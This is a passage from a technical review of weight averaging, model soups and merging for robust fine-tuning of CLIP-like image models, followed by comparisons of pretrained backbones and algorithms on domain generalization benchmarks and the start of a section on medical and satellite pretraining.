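| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 2.9 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 2.3 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 1.6 | 73.9 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 0.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

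At $a=0.5$, the mixture beats both original models on all six tests. By $a=0.4$, it already has 12.2 of the 13 points that fine-tuning adds on ImageNet, and its average accuracy under shift is 5.4 points above zero-shot CLIP's. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 still falls throughout as $a$ increases, so WiSE-FT improves accuracy under shift without keeping all of CLIP's original advantage there. On ImageNet, the $a=0.5$ mixture scores about one point below the feature penalty tested by Morelli and colleagues, and the two do equally well under shift.

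The midpoint is not always the best compromise. With BASIC-L, a stronger image-text model, the zero-shot version averaged 84.1% under shift, compared with 83.4% for the midpoint. With ALIGN, another image-text model, the midpoint was 1.9 points worse on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model.

Mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned models can help even when the zero-shot model is very poor. On iWildCam's new cameras, zero-shot CLIP had a macro F1 of 15.5, the fine-tuned model 39.9, and the midpoint between them 46.1. Most training methods that keep a model close to its starting point did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on this task.

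### Why a mixture can beat both models

If fine-tuning changes only the linear classifier, mixing the weights is exactly the same as mixing the outputs. With $g(x)$ for the frozen image features and $W_0$ and $W_1$ for the two classifiers,

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-a)W_0+aW_1\big]=(1-a)\,g(x)^\top W_0+a\,g(x)^\top W_1 .$$

Averaging two models' outputs helps when they make different mistakes and the model that is right is usually the more confident one. Suppose two models have to tell tortoises from sea turtles. The table shows each model's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, so a positive number means the model answered correctly.

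| Picture | Zero-shot model | Fine-tuned model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | +1 | +4 | +2.5 |
| Photograph B | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Sketch A | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Sketch B | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Sketch C | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Each model classifies three pictures correctly, and the average classifies four correctly. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that both models make, as they do on sketch C. Whether it corrects a mistake that only one model makes depends on how confident each model is. If the fine-tuned model scored sketch A at −5 instead of −1, the average would be −1 and the picture would be misclassified.

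CLIP behaves much like the models in the table. Wortsman and colleagues found that its zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers made different mistakes, and that the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet while the zero-shot one was more confident under shift. When the two disagreed, the mixture's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often on the shifted tests, except on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

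Calibrated ensembles address the case where one model is too confident. Calibration rescales each model's scores so that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the ensemble averages the calibrated outputs. In a separate 2022 paper, Kumar and colleagues found that such ensembles can reduce the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the two models' outputs could reduce the trade-off without calibration, perhaps because each model was already more confident where it was more accurate. An output ensemble of two models takes twice as much computation per image as WiSE-FT.

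### When averaging weights works

End-to-end fine-tuning changes every layer, so averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging outputs. For most pairs of networks, averaging the weights works badly. For example, suppose a network with two weights, $f(x)=v\,b\,x$, should output 4 when $x=1$. The weights $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give 4, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives 0. Two training runs that both start at $(1,1)$ might instead end at $(1.6,2.5)$ and $(2.5,1.6)$. Both give 4, and their average, $(2.05,2.05)$, gives about 4.2.

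Two models are linearly connected if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. If the error rises in between, there is an error barrier. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on when models are linearly connected. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from scratch on ImageNet, with the same initial weights but the data in a different order, and averaging the weights of each pair gave a network no better than random guessing. Averaging worked when the two runs shared the early part of their training. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are linearly connected, and that averaging their weights gives a model at least as accurate as either one.

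WiSE-FT relies on a similar connection between the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and the five shifts, accuracy at every value of $a$ was at least as high as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. In the table above, the two models average 56.0% under shift, while the midpoint scores 63.0%. Neyshabur and colleagues conjecture that points between two solutions lie closer to the centre of a low-error region, but why accuracy follows this pattern between the pretrained and fine-tuned models remains an open problem. WiSE-FT also needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, because that model is one end of the line.

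Fine-tuning models from the same starting point does not guarantee a low-error path between them. In the model soup experiments, high learning rates moved models far from their starting point and produced error barriers. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that averaged models could perform worse than the individual models when the training settings were extreme or the classifiers started from different random weights.

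### Averaging many fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data, and discard the rest. A model soup instead averages the weights of several versions. A uniform soup includes every version. For a greedy soup, the developer ranks the versions by held-out accuracy, adds them one at a time, and keeps each one only if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall.

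Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with 72 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of data augmentation. They used about 2% of ImageNet's training images as held-out data to choose models for the greedy soup, which included five of the 72.

| Method | What runs on each image | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
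| Best single model on ImageNet | One model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | One model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup | One model | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | One model | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble | Every member | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy output ensemble | Every selected member | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under distribution shift, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which model is more robust. Both soups are more accurate under shift than either single model. The uniform soup is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the best single model because it includes some weak models.

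Output ensembles are a little more accurate on ImageNet, but soups match or beat them under distribution shift and take a fraction of the compute to run. Results were similar for 58 versions of ViT-G, a much larger model pretrained on Google's labelled images. A greedy soup of 14 versions scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under shift, while a greedy output ensemble scored 90.93% and 84.33%.

Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the gap between the two methods. For two models mixed in proportions $1-a$ and $a$, the difference in loss is

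$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{a(1-a)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{da^2}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right),$$

where $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two models' rescaled class scores and $Y$ is a class drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. If the loss forms a bowl along the line between the models, the second derivative is positive and favours the soup. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two models are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation tracked the real differences closely once the highest learning rate was left out.

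Output ensembles improve calibration, but model soups did not have the same effect. An ensemble may therefore be worth the extra compute when a user needs to know how far to trust each prediction.

### Averaging along one training run

Another way to get many models is to save the weights repeatedly during a single run. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, keep a simple running average of the parameters, starting at a step $t_0$ shortly after training begins:

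$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s .$$

*SWAD* (2021) introduced this kind of averaging to domain generalization, and *CLIPood* also uses it. *SWAD* uses validation results to choose which stretch of training to average over, which adds three settings and requires validation two to six times as often as usual. Arpit and colleagues found that simple averaging works just as well when training starts from a pretrained model.

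Averaging also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. During ordinary training, accuracy on an unseen domain swings widely from one checkpoint to the next, even while validation accuracy on the training domains is stable. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife-camera pictures, Arpit and colleagues measured how closely the two accuracies agreed in ranking a run's checkpoints. Across the four test locations, the rank correlation was 0.03 to 0.30 without averaging and 0.52 to 0.90 with it. The correlation remained poor across separately trained models, so averaging helps to choose a checkpoint within a run but not to choose the best run. They also averaged the outputs of several of these averaged models, which gave better accuracy than an ordinary ensemble but also required running every model on each input.

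An exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent steps more weight, is closely related to WiSE-FT. If the average starts from the pretrained weights and keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value at each of $T$ steps, the pretrained weights make up a share $\beta^T$ of the final average. Wortsman and colleagues show that the final average equals WiSE-FT with $a=1-\beta^T$, applied to an average of the weights from the run that excludes the starting weights. With $\beta=0.9999$ and 10,000 steps, $a$ is about 0.63.

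*SWAD* attributes the success of weight averaging to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Ramé and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that the flatness argument does not control the size of the distribution shift, and that sharpness-aware minimization, which optimizes for flatness directly, does worse than weight averaging under shift.

### Which errors averaging removes

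Ramé and colleagues explain weight averaging by its similarity to output ensembling. If $M$ models lie close together, the output of their averaged weights differs from their average output by an amount proportional to the square of their distance. In the example with two weights, the models at $(1.6,2.5)$ and $(2.5,1.6)$ each differ from their average by 0.45 in both weights, and the averaged network's output differs from their average output by $0.45^2\approx 0.2$.

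For squared error and models from similar but randomly varying training runs, the expected error of the averaged model on the shifted data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

Bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much a single run's prediction scatters around that average, and covariance measures how much the predictions of two runs deviate from it in the same direction. The last term, locality, is the error added by averaging weights instead of outputs, and it grows with the distance $\bar\Delta$ between the models.

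Suppose the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, and ignore locality. The covariance might be 1 for models from separate runs and 3 for models saved during the same run, which resemble each other more.

| Models averaged | Error, separate runs | Error, same run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2.15 | 4.05 |

Averaging cannot reduce the bias, and the covariance limits how much of the variance it can remove. To lower the covariance, diverse weight averaging (DiWA) fine-tunes models in separate runs with different settings. The runs start from the same pretrained network and initial classifier, and the settings vary only mildly, so the models stay close enough to average.

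Ramé and colleagues trained models on clip art, product pictures and photographs from OfficeHome and tested them on art. They compared averaging the weights of up to 60 models from separate runs with averaging up to 60 checkpoints from one good run. Both averages started at the same accuracy and improved as more models were added, but the average of separate runs improved more. Averaging weights also did slightly but consistently better than averaging outputs.

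The decomposition predicts which shifts averaging can help with. Under simplifying assumptions that suit very wide networks, Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. Averaging reduces variance, so it should help with new kinds of images. It does not reduce bias, which grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data either.

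### Choosing the mixing value

Published WiSE-FT results often include a version with the "optimal" $a$. Wortsman and colleagues chose this value separately for each test, taking whichever $a$ scored highest. A developer could not do this, because the images from the shifted distribution are supposed to be unknown.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the optimal value of $a$ beat $a=0.5$ by 0.5 points on the average of the five shifts and by 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $a=0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift, but that advice also comes from looking at test results. It held up on six further shifts, where $a=0.5$ beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points. Smaller values of $a$ worked better when there were few labelled examples per class.

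A developer could instead choose $a$ by accuracy on ordinary held-out images. The full results for ViT-B/16 suggest that WiSE-FT would still improve accuracy under shift, though by less than if $a$ were chosen using the shifted tests. ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% for $a$ between 0.65 and 0.75, where average accuracy under shift is 59.8% to 61.4%. That is two to four points below the best mixture but still above both original models.

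The same problem affects ordinary fine-tuning, often more severely. Wortsman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with two different learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. Greedy soups avoid part of the problem because they use only ImageNet images to choose which models to average.

### Merging with fewer models

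Soups need dozens of fine-tuned models, and recent work tries to get similar results from one or two. An earlier method, Model Stock, merges two fine-tuned models and uses the pretrained model as an anchor. In each layer it averages the two models' updates, meaning their changes from the pretrained weights, and multiplies the result by

$$\lambda=\frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the updates. If the updates point the same way, $\lambda=1$ and the method takes the plain average. If they are perpendicular, $\lambda=0$ and the layer returns to its pretrained weights.

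Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, applied Model Stock to all 2,415 pairs of 70 models from the soup experiments. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better model in the pair on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts. They conclude that merging works when the updates are well aligned.

This seems to conflict with the soup experiments, in which averaging gained more when the angle between two models' updates was larger. But the soup experiments compared an average with the mean accuracy of its two members, while the 2026 study compared it with the better member, which is a harder test when one member is weak. Model Stock also returns layers to their pretrained weights when updates disagree. Both results are consistent with Ramé and colleagues' theory, under which the averaged models should make different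 errors but have similar weights.

MonoSoup, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, needs only one fine-tuned model. It uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's update into a few strong directions, $W_{\text{high}}$, and many weak ones, $W_{\text{low}}$, and then gives the two parts new weights:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_0+(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{high}}+\lambda\,W_{\text{low}},\qquad \lambda=\rho+(1-\rho)\,c .$$

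Here $c^2$ is the weak directions' share of the update's squared size, and $\rho$ is the squared ratio of the largest weak singular value to the largest overall. If the weak directions hold a quarter of the squared size and $\rho=0.04$, then $c=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.52$. Both parts of the update shrink to about half, roughly as they would at the midpoint of WiSE-FT. In other layers, the two weights can differ. Discarding the weak directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifts.

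The next table shows results for MonoSoup on four of the 70 models. In the same comparison, the greedy soup scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.7% under distribution shift.

| Fine-tuned model | ImageNet before and after (%) | Average under shift before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38 → 80.34 | 47.96 → 48.94 |
| Best under shift | 78.11 → 78.21 | 50.67 → 50.91 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99 → 77.38 | 38.64 → 45.22 |
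| Worst under shift | 76.53 → 78.03 | 36.71 → 42.78 |

MonoSoup mainly helps weak models. Under distribution shift, it matches the greedy soup only when it starts from the model that already performs best under shift, which a developer could not identify without shifted test data. When it starts from the best model on ImageNet, it is almost two points behind the greedy soup. Unlike soups, it needs no extra training runs and no data. It also improves on WiSE-FT, since mixing the pretrained model with a MonoSoup version of the fine-tuned model gave a better trade-off between ImageNet and the shifts than mixing it with the ordinary fine-tuned model.

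In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) combine the weights of a pretrained model and two fine-tuned models. Their search tries points on the lines from the pretrained model through each fine-tuned model and through the average of the two, including points beyond the fine-tuned models and their average. It keeps the point that scores best on a validation set, then repeats with smaller steps. They validated on either ImageNet images or 20% of one shifted test set, and reported accuracy on the remaining 80%. The average in the table covers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

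| Method for merging two CLIP ViT-B/32 models | ImageNet (%) | Average of the three shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78.97 | 43.58 |
| Model Stock | 79.67 | 48.85 |
| Anchored search, validated on ImageNet | 79.46 | 47.49 |
| Anchored search, validated on ImageNet-Sketch | 77.21 | 51.91 |
| Anchored search, validated on ImageNet-R | 71.31 | 51.36 |

With about 10,000 labelled sketches for validation, the search beat Model Stock by three points under shift, and the gain carried over to ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It lost 2.5 points on ImageNet, or more than 8 when renditions guided the search. With only ImageNet images for validation, it did worse than Model Stock both on ImageNet and under shift. Keeping the validation and test images separate avoids choosing on the test set, but it assumes that the developer already has labelled examples of some shift. Buades and Lisani did not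 give WiSE-FT the same shifted images for choosing $a$, so it is unclear from their comparison how much of the gain comes from the search and how much from the extra information.

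## In domain generalization benchmarks, does the pretrained model matter more than the algorithm?

Researchers usually introduce a domain generalization method by showing that it outscores earlier methods on a standard benchmark. Scores have risen a lot, but newer methods tend to start from CLIP, while older ones started from weaker models. The rise could therefore come from the pretrained model, the algorithm or both.

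### DomainBed and its 2020 result

The standard benchmark is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. Most studies use five of its datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
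| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras in four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches, doodles | 345 | 586,575 |

For each dataset, researchers hold out one domain, train on the others and measure accuracy on the held-out domain. They repeat this for each domain, average the results, and then average over the five datasets, so PACS counts as much as DomainNet. They choose settings such as the learning rate using images held back from the training domains.

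Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned standard training matched or beat many methods designed for domain generalization. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, credit this result with changing how the field understands its progress. The result suggested that many reported gains had come from weak baselines and inconsistent testing.

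### Changing the backbone

A pretrained backbone makes a large difference compared with no pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and fine-tuned a CLIP model, averaging the weights along the training run in both cases. Average accuracy over the five datasets was 28.0% for the ResNet-50 and 73.6% for the CLIP model. The difference in architecture is unlikely to explain a gap of 45.6 points. Four of the datasets have fewer than 25,000 images, which is very little to learn from without pretraining.

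The difference between two pretrained models is much smaller. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (Ding, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image network and one with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper's own method, HAM, trains a separate image network for each training domain and then merges the weights.

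| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | Gain from the larger backbone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.5 | 70.3 | 7.8 |
| Standard training | 66.8 | 75.6 | 8.8 |
| CLIPood | 70.6 | 78.6 | 8.0 |
| HAM | 70.9 | 79.0 | 8.1 |
| Gain from standard training to HAM (points) | 4.1 | 3.4 | |

Changing the backbone added about eight points with every method, while switching from standard training to the best method added about four. Both backbones had the same kind of pretraining, so the eight-point gain reflects a better network rather than more varied data.

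Much of HAM's gain came from simple steps. On OfficeHome, a plain average of the separately trained networks scored 86.5%, compared with 83.2% for standard training and 87.3% for full HAM.

### Many algorithms on one backbone

Teterwak and colleagues varied the algorithm but started every model in the next table from the same CLIP ViT-B/16, pretrained on LAION-400M. The last row shows a reference model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested on the remaining 20%.

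| Method | Average of five datasets (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.5 | 33.2 |
| CORAL (makes feature statistics match across domains) | 65.0 | 39.6 |
| Standard training | 65.5 | 39.0 |
| LP-FT | 66.3 | 38.5 |
| SAGM (searches for flat minima) | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 49.0 |
| Attention tuning (trains only the attention layers) | 72.7 | 49.1 |
| Running average of the weights | 73.6 | 50.7 |
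| MIRO | 75.0 | 54.3 |
| MIRO with a running average | 77.7 | 58.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 86.8 | 92.4 |

These results show that the algorithm can matter a lot. CLIPood beat standard training by 12.6 points with the same backbone. Standard training, which fine-tunes the model on the other domains, scored six points below the zero-shot model on average.

The methods that did well all preserve part of the pretrained model. MIRO, CLIPood and weight averaging limit how far the model moves from its pretrained start, and attention tuning freezes most of the network. CORAL trains the model to use features that the training domains share, without protecting the pretrained ones. It scored no better than standard training, so the 2020 result still held for this older kind of method.

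But the 12.6-point gap probably overstates what a good algorithm adds. In Ding and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, CLIPood scored 78.6%, almost exactly what Teterwak and colleagues found. Standard training scored 75.6%, ten points higher than in the earlier study, so CLIPood's lead shrank to three points. On TerraIncognita, standard training scored 59.7% and slightly outperformed CLIPood.

The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Teterwak and colleagues used a default of 0.00005, while Ding and colleagues searched over 0.000005 and 0.00001. A lower rate changes the weights less, so it also helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The two studies also used different versions of CLIP and differed in other settings. But Ding and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no incentive to make the baseline look good, so their smaller gap is more convincing. Aminbeidokhti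 and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between CLIPood and ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet.

### Pictures that the backbone had already learned

Teterwak and colleagues also asked which pictures the methods get right. Their alignment hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on a picture if, and only if, the pretrained model had already matched it closely to its class name. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, they define the alignment score as

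$$A(x,y)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(y)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert},$$

where $f_I(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the picture and $f_T(y)$ is its vector for a sentence such as "A photo of a tortoise". They calculate the score before fine-tuning and then measure accuracy afterwards.

They discarded test pictures with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those with scores above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They counted the remaining pictures as well learned if they scored above 0.21, where accuracy began to rise sharply, and as poorly learned if they scored below it. They call this threshold somewhat subjective. Training still used all the pictures.

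| Method | Well-learned pictures (%) | Poorly learned pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with a running average | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly learned images than on the well-learned ones. Similarity to the pretraining data predicted accuracy much less well. When Teterwak and colleagues split the images by how closely the nearest LAION image resembled them, the two groups averaged 76.2% and 69.9%. This may be because a model can train on a very similar image whose caption has no useful information about the class.

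Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and do not learn new features that generalize. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Poorly learned pictures are also harder in themselves, since even the model trained on the test domain scored 15.2 points lower on them. The object in these pictures is often small or shares the scene with other things. For example, the poorly learned cars in one VLCS collection tended to appear among historic buildings.

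CLIPood also gained more over the zero-shot model on the poorly learned pictures (9.0 points) than on the well-learned ones (5.7). Results for individual PACS pictures show the same pattern.

| PACS pictures | Number | Zero-shot wrong, CLIPood right | Zero-shot right, CLIPood wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well learned | 8,621 | 70 | 179 |
| Poorly learned | 1,065 | 62 | 15 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the pictures that CLIP had already learned well and raised it on the poorly learned ones. The fine-tuned model still misclassified 98 of the 160 poorly learned pictures that the zero-shot model had gotten wrong. Some improvement on this group is expected, because the split selects pictures on which the zero-shot model is likely to do badly.

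The "if and only if" in the hypothesis is also too strong. CLIPood correctly classified 87.2% of the poorly learned PACS images but only 63.5% of the well-learned TerraIncognita images. The score is a good guide to which images will be difficult, but accuracy also depends on other factors, such as the number of classes and how easily they are confused.

The choice among strong pretrained models made less difference. Teterwak and colleagues ran MIRO with a running average on OfficeHome and PACS, using their usual CLIP model, OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2. The three backbones scored within 3.3 points of one another on both groups of pictures. In the earlier comparison, CLIPood beat standard training by 13.3 and 11.6 points on the same two datasets.

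The DINOv2 result also bears on a dispute about how to test domain generalization. Yu and colleagues recommended in 2024 that studies use models pretrained without labels, because a model pretrained with labels may already contain information about the test classes. DINOv2 learned without captions or labels and scored about as well as CLIP, so captions can't explain most of the accuracy on these two datasets.

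### The gap on TerraIncognita

The best methods come close to the reference model, which trained on the test domain, except on TerraIncognita, where CLIPood scored 58.5% and the reference model 92.4%. That gap accounts for 6.8 of the 8.7 points between their five-dataset averages. On the other four datasets, CLIPood averages 83.0% and the reference model 85.4%. CLIPood is ahead on OfficeHome, by 88.3% to 86.2%, which is possible because the reference model used standard fine-tuning, which probably erased some of what CLIP had learned.

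TerraIncognita is different because the zero-shot model is weak there, with 33.2% accuracy on ten classes, so preserving it is not enough. Algorithms do help. In the same study, CLIPood is 19.5 points better than standard training. But in Ding and colleagues' tests, where standard training did much better than in that study, HAM beat it by only 1.7 points.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because the reference model trained on pictures from the same cameras that took its test pictures. It could therefore learn each location's background and which animals usually appear there, so its 92.4% is not a fair target for a method tested on locations it has never seen. Still, the gap is more than 30 points, which is too large to dismiss.

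### Should a method preserve CLIP's visual features?

The best methods above keep CLIP's visual features, but Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* that this is a mistake. They measured how much a network's vectors reveal about a picture's class and about its domain. The vectors from three image networks, including CLIP's and DINOv2, revealed a lot about both. Those from text networks revealed the class but almost nothing about the domain. In a related test, CLIP's text vectors stayed stable across domains even though the captions described each picture's style.

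Their method therefore ignores CLIP's image network as a guide and trains an image network against fixed text vectors. In outline, it minimizes

$$-I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the picture, $Y$ its class, $Z$ the vector the network produces and $I$ the mutual information. The first term rewards vectors that reveal the class. The second penalizes anything else that they reveal about the picture, such as whether a tortoise is a sketch or a photograph, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training pulls each image's vector towards the text vector for its class and draws the images of a class together.

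Lyou and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with several backbones. These results challenge the idea that a method has to preserve visual features, but not the importance of pretraining, because the text vectors also come from CLIP. They are also in some tension with the ImageNet results of Morelli and colleagues, whose simple penalty on changes to CLIP's image features worked better than most alternatives. Discarding style may suit DomainBed because its classes are the same in every domain and style is mostly a distraction.

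### Video, sound and other kinds of data

Two benchmarks published in 2026, both called MMDG-Bench, test domain generalization on data that combine modalities such as video and sound. Their conclusions about algorithms differ. Both use EPIC-Kitchens, which shows eight actions in three kitchens, and HAC, which shows seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters.

Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods under the same tuning procedure. With video and sound, the best specialized method beat standard training by 2.0 points on HAC and 5.1 on EPIC-Kitchens. When they retested five of the methods with transformer backbones, the best gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points. Results varied by one or two points between random seeds, so little or none of the advantage remained. The method that did best on HAC with the original backbones did worse than standard training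 with the transformers.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMDG-Bench*, argue instead that domain generalization techniques bring consistent gains. They combined four multimodal learning techniques with different domain generalization techniques. One variant uses the multimodal techniques with standard training, which separates their effect from that of domain generalization. The table gives results with video, sound and motion data, and corrects the averages in the paper that don't match the accuracies behind them.

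| Backbone and test | Standard training (%) | Multimodal techniques added (%) | Best domain generalization technique added as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, HAC | 65.5 | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| Convolutional, EPIC-Kitchens | 61.4 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Transformer, HAC | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, EPIC-Kitchens | 61.2 | 66.4 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the techniques for combining modalities. Domain generalization techniques added 2.7 points in one case and less than a point in the others, even though the last column reports the best of several. The two benchmarks' results are therefore more similar than their conclusions. Changing the backbone raised the accuracy of standard training by 13.4 points on HAC, more than any technique did, but made no difference on EPIC-Kitchens.

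The benefit of pretraining also depends on the task. Dong and colleagues tested CLIP on HAC without further training. Its largest version scored 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best method they had trained and 92.8% for a model trained on the test domain. The shift there is mainly in visual style, and the web is full of pictures of cartoons and animals. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best general-purpose model, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for standard training. General pretraining had evidently not prepared it to distinguish similar actions filmed from the cook's point of view.

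The algorithm mattered most in a task with little or no help from pretraining. Dong and colleagues diagnosed motor faults from vibration and sound using a small four-layer network, apparently without pretraining. On unfamiliar operating conditions, the best method scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for standard training. But the method that did best on EPIC-Kitchens scored slightly below standard training, so a developer could not have identified the best method from results on another task.

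*Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) found that the backbone could also matter more than the algorithm for graphs, which are data made up of nodes and the links between them. The study compared conventional graph networks, in which each node gathers information from its neighbours, with transformers, in which every node can draw on every other, and with a hybrid of the two. Across four distribution shifts, transformer and hybrid networks with standard training generalized better than conventional networks with specialized algorithms. Niv and Rabin say that the choice of backbone was more critical than the algorithm "in certain cases". The backbones differed in architecture, not pretraining data, so the study is evidence for choosing a better network but does not test whether varied pretraining would help on graphs.

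## Do medical and satellite imaging models gain more from pretraining on their own kind of image?

Medical and satellite images look very different from web photographs, so pretraining on general images may prepare a model poorly for them. A developer can start from a model pretrained on general images, pretrain from scratch on unlabelled images of the target kind, or pretrain on general images first and then on the target kind. For medical images, the evidence favours the third option. There is less evidence on satellite images, and most of it concerns ordinary accuracy rather than accuracy under distribution shift.

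### Why web photographs may be a poor start

Medical and satellite images differ from everyday photographs. X-rays and mammograms are grey, pathology images show thin slices of stained tissue at several magnifications, and satellites record bands of the spectrum that an ordinary camera does not. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) reviews a 2019 study by Raghu and colleagues, who found that ImageNet pretraining did not always improve medical models. It did speed up training, and it helped most when labelled images were scarce.

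Labelled images are usually scarce because labelling them takes experts and sometimes years of waiting. In one task that Azizi and colleagues studied, predicting whether patients survive colorectal cancer for five years, collecting 645 examples takes more than five years.

The shifts are different too. Hospitals differ in their patients, the chemicals and procedures they use to stain tissue, and the machines they use to scan it. Crops and forests vary by region and season. Developers can rarely collect labels for every hospital or region where people will use their model, but unlabelled images are much easier to get.

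### How a model learns from unlabelled images

Self-supervised pretraining makes up a task whose answers are already in the images. In masked reconstruction, the task is to fill in missing pieces. A typical setup divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hides 75% of them at random, so that 49 remain visible. An encoder network turns the visible patches into features, and a smaller decoder network predicts the pixels of the 147 hidden ones. Training minimizes the average squared error on the hidden patches,

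$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat x_i-x_i\rVert^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat x_i$ the prediction. To continue a blood vessel across a gap in a retinal photograph, the network has to learn how vessels branch and narrow. Developers then discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder on whatever labels they have.

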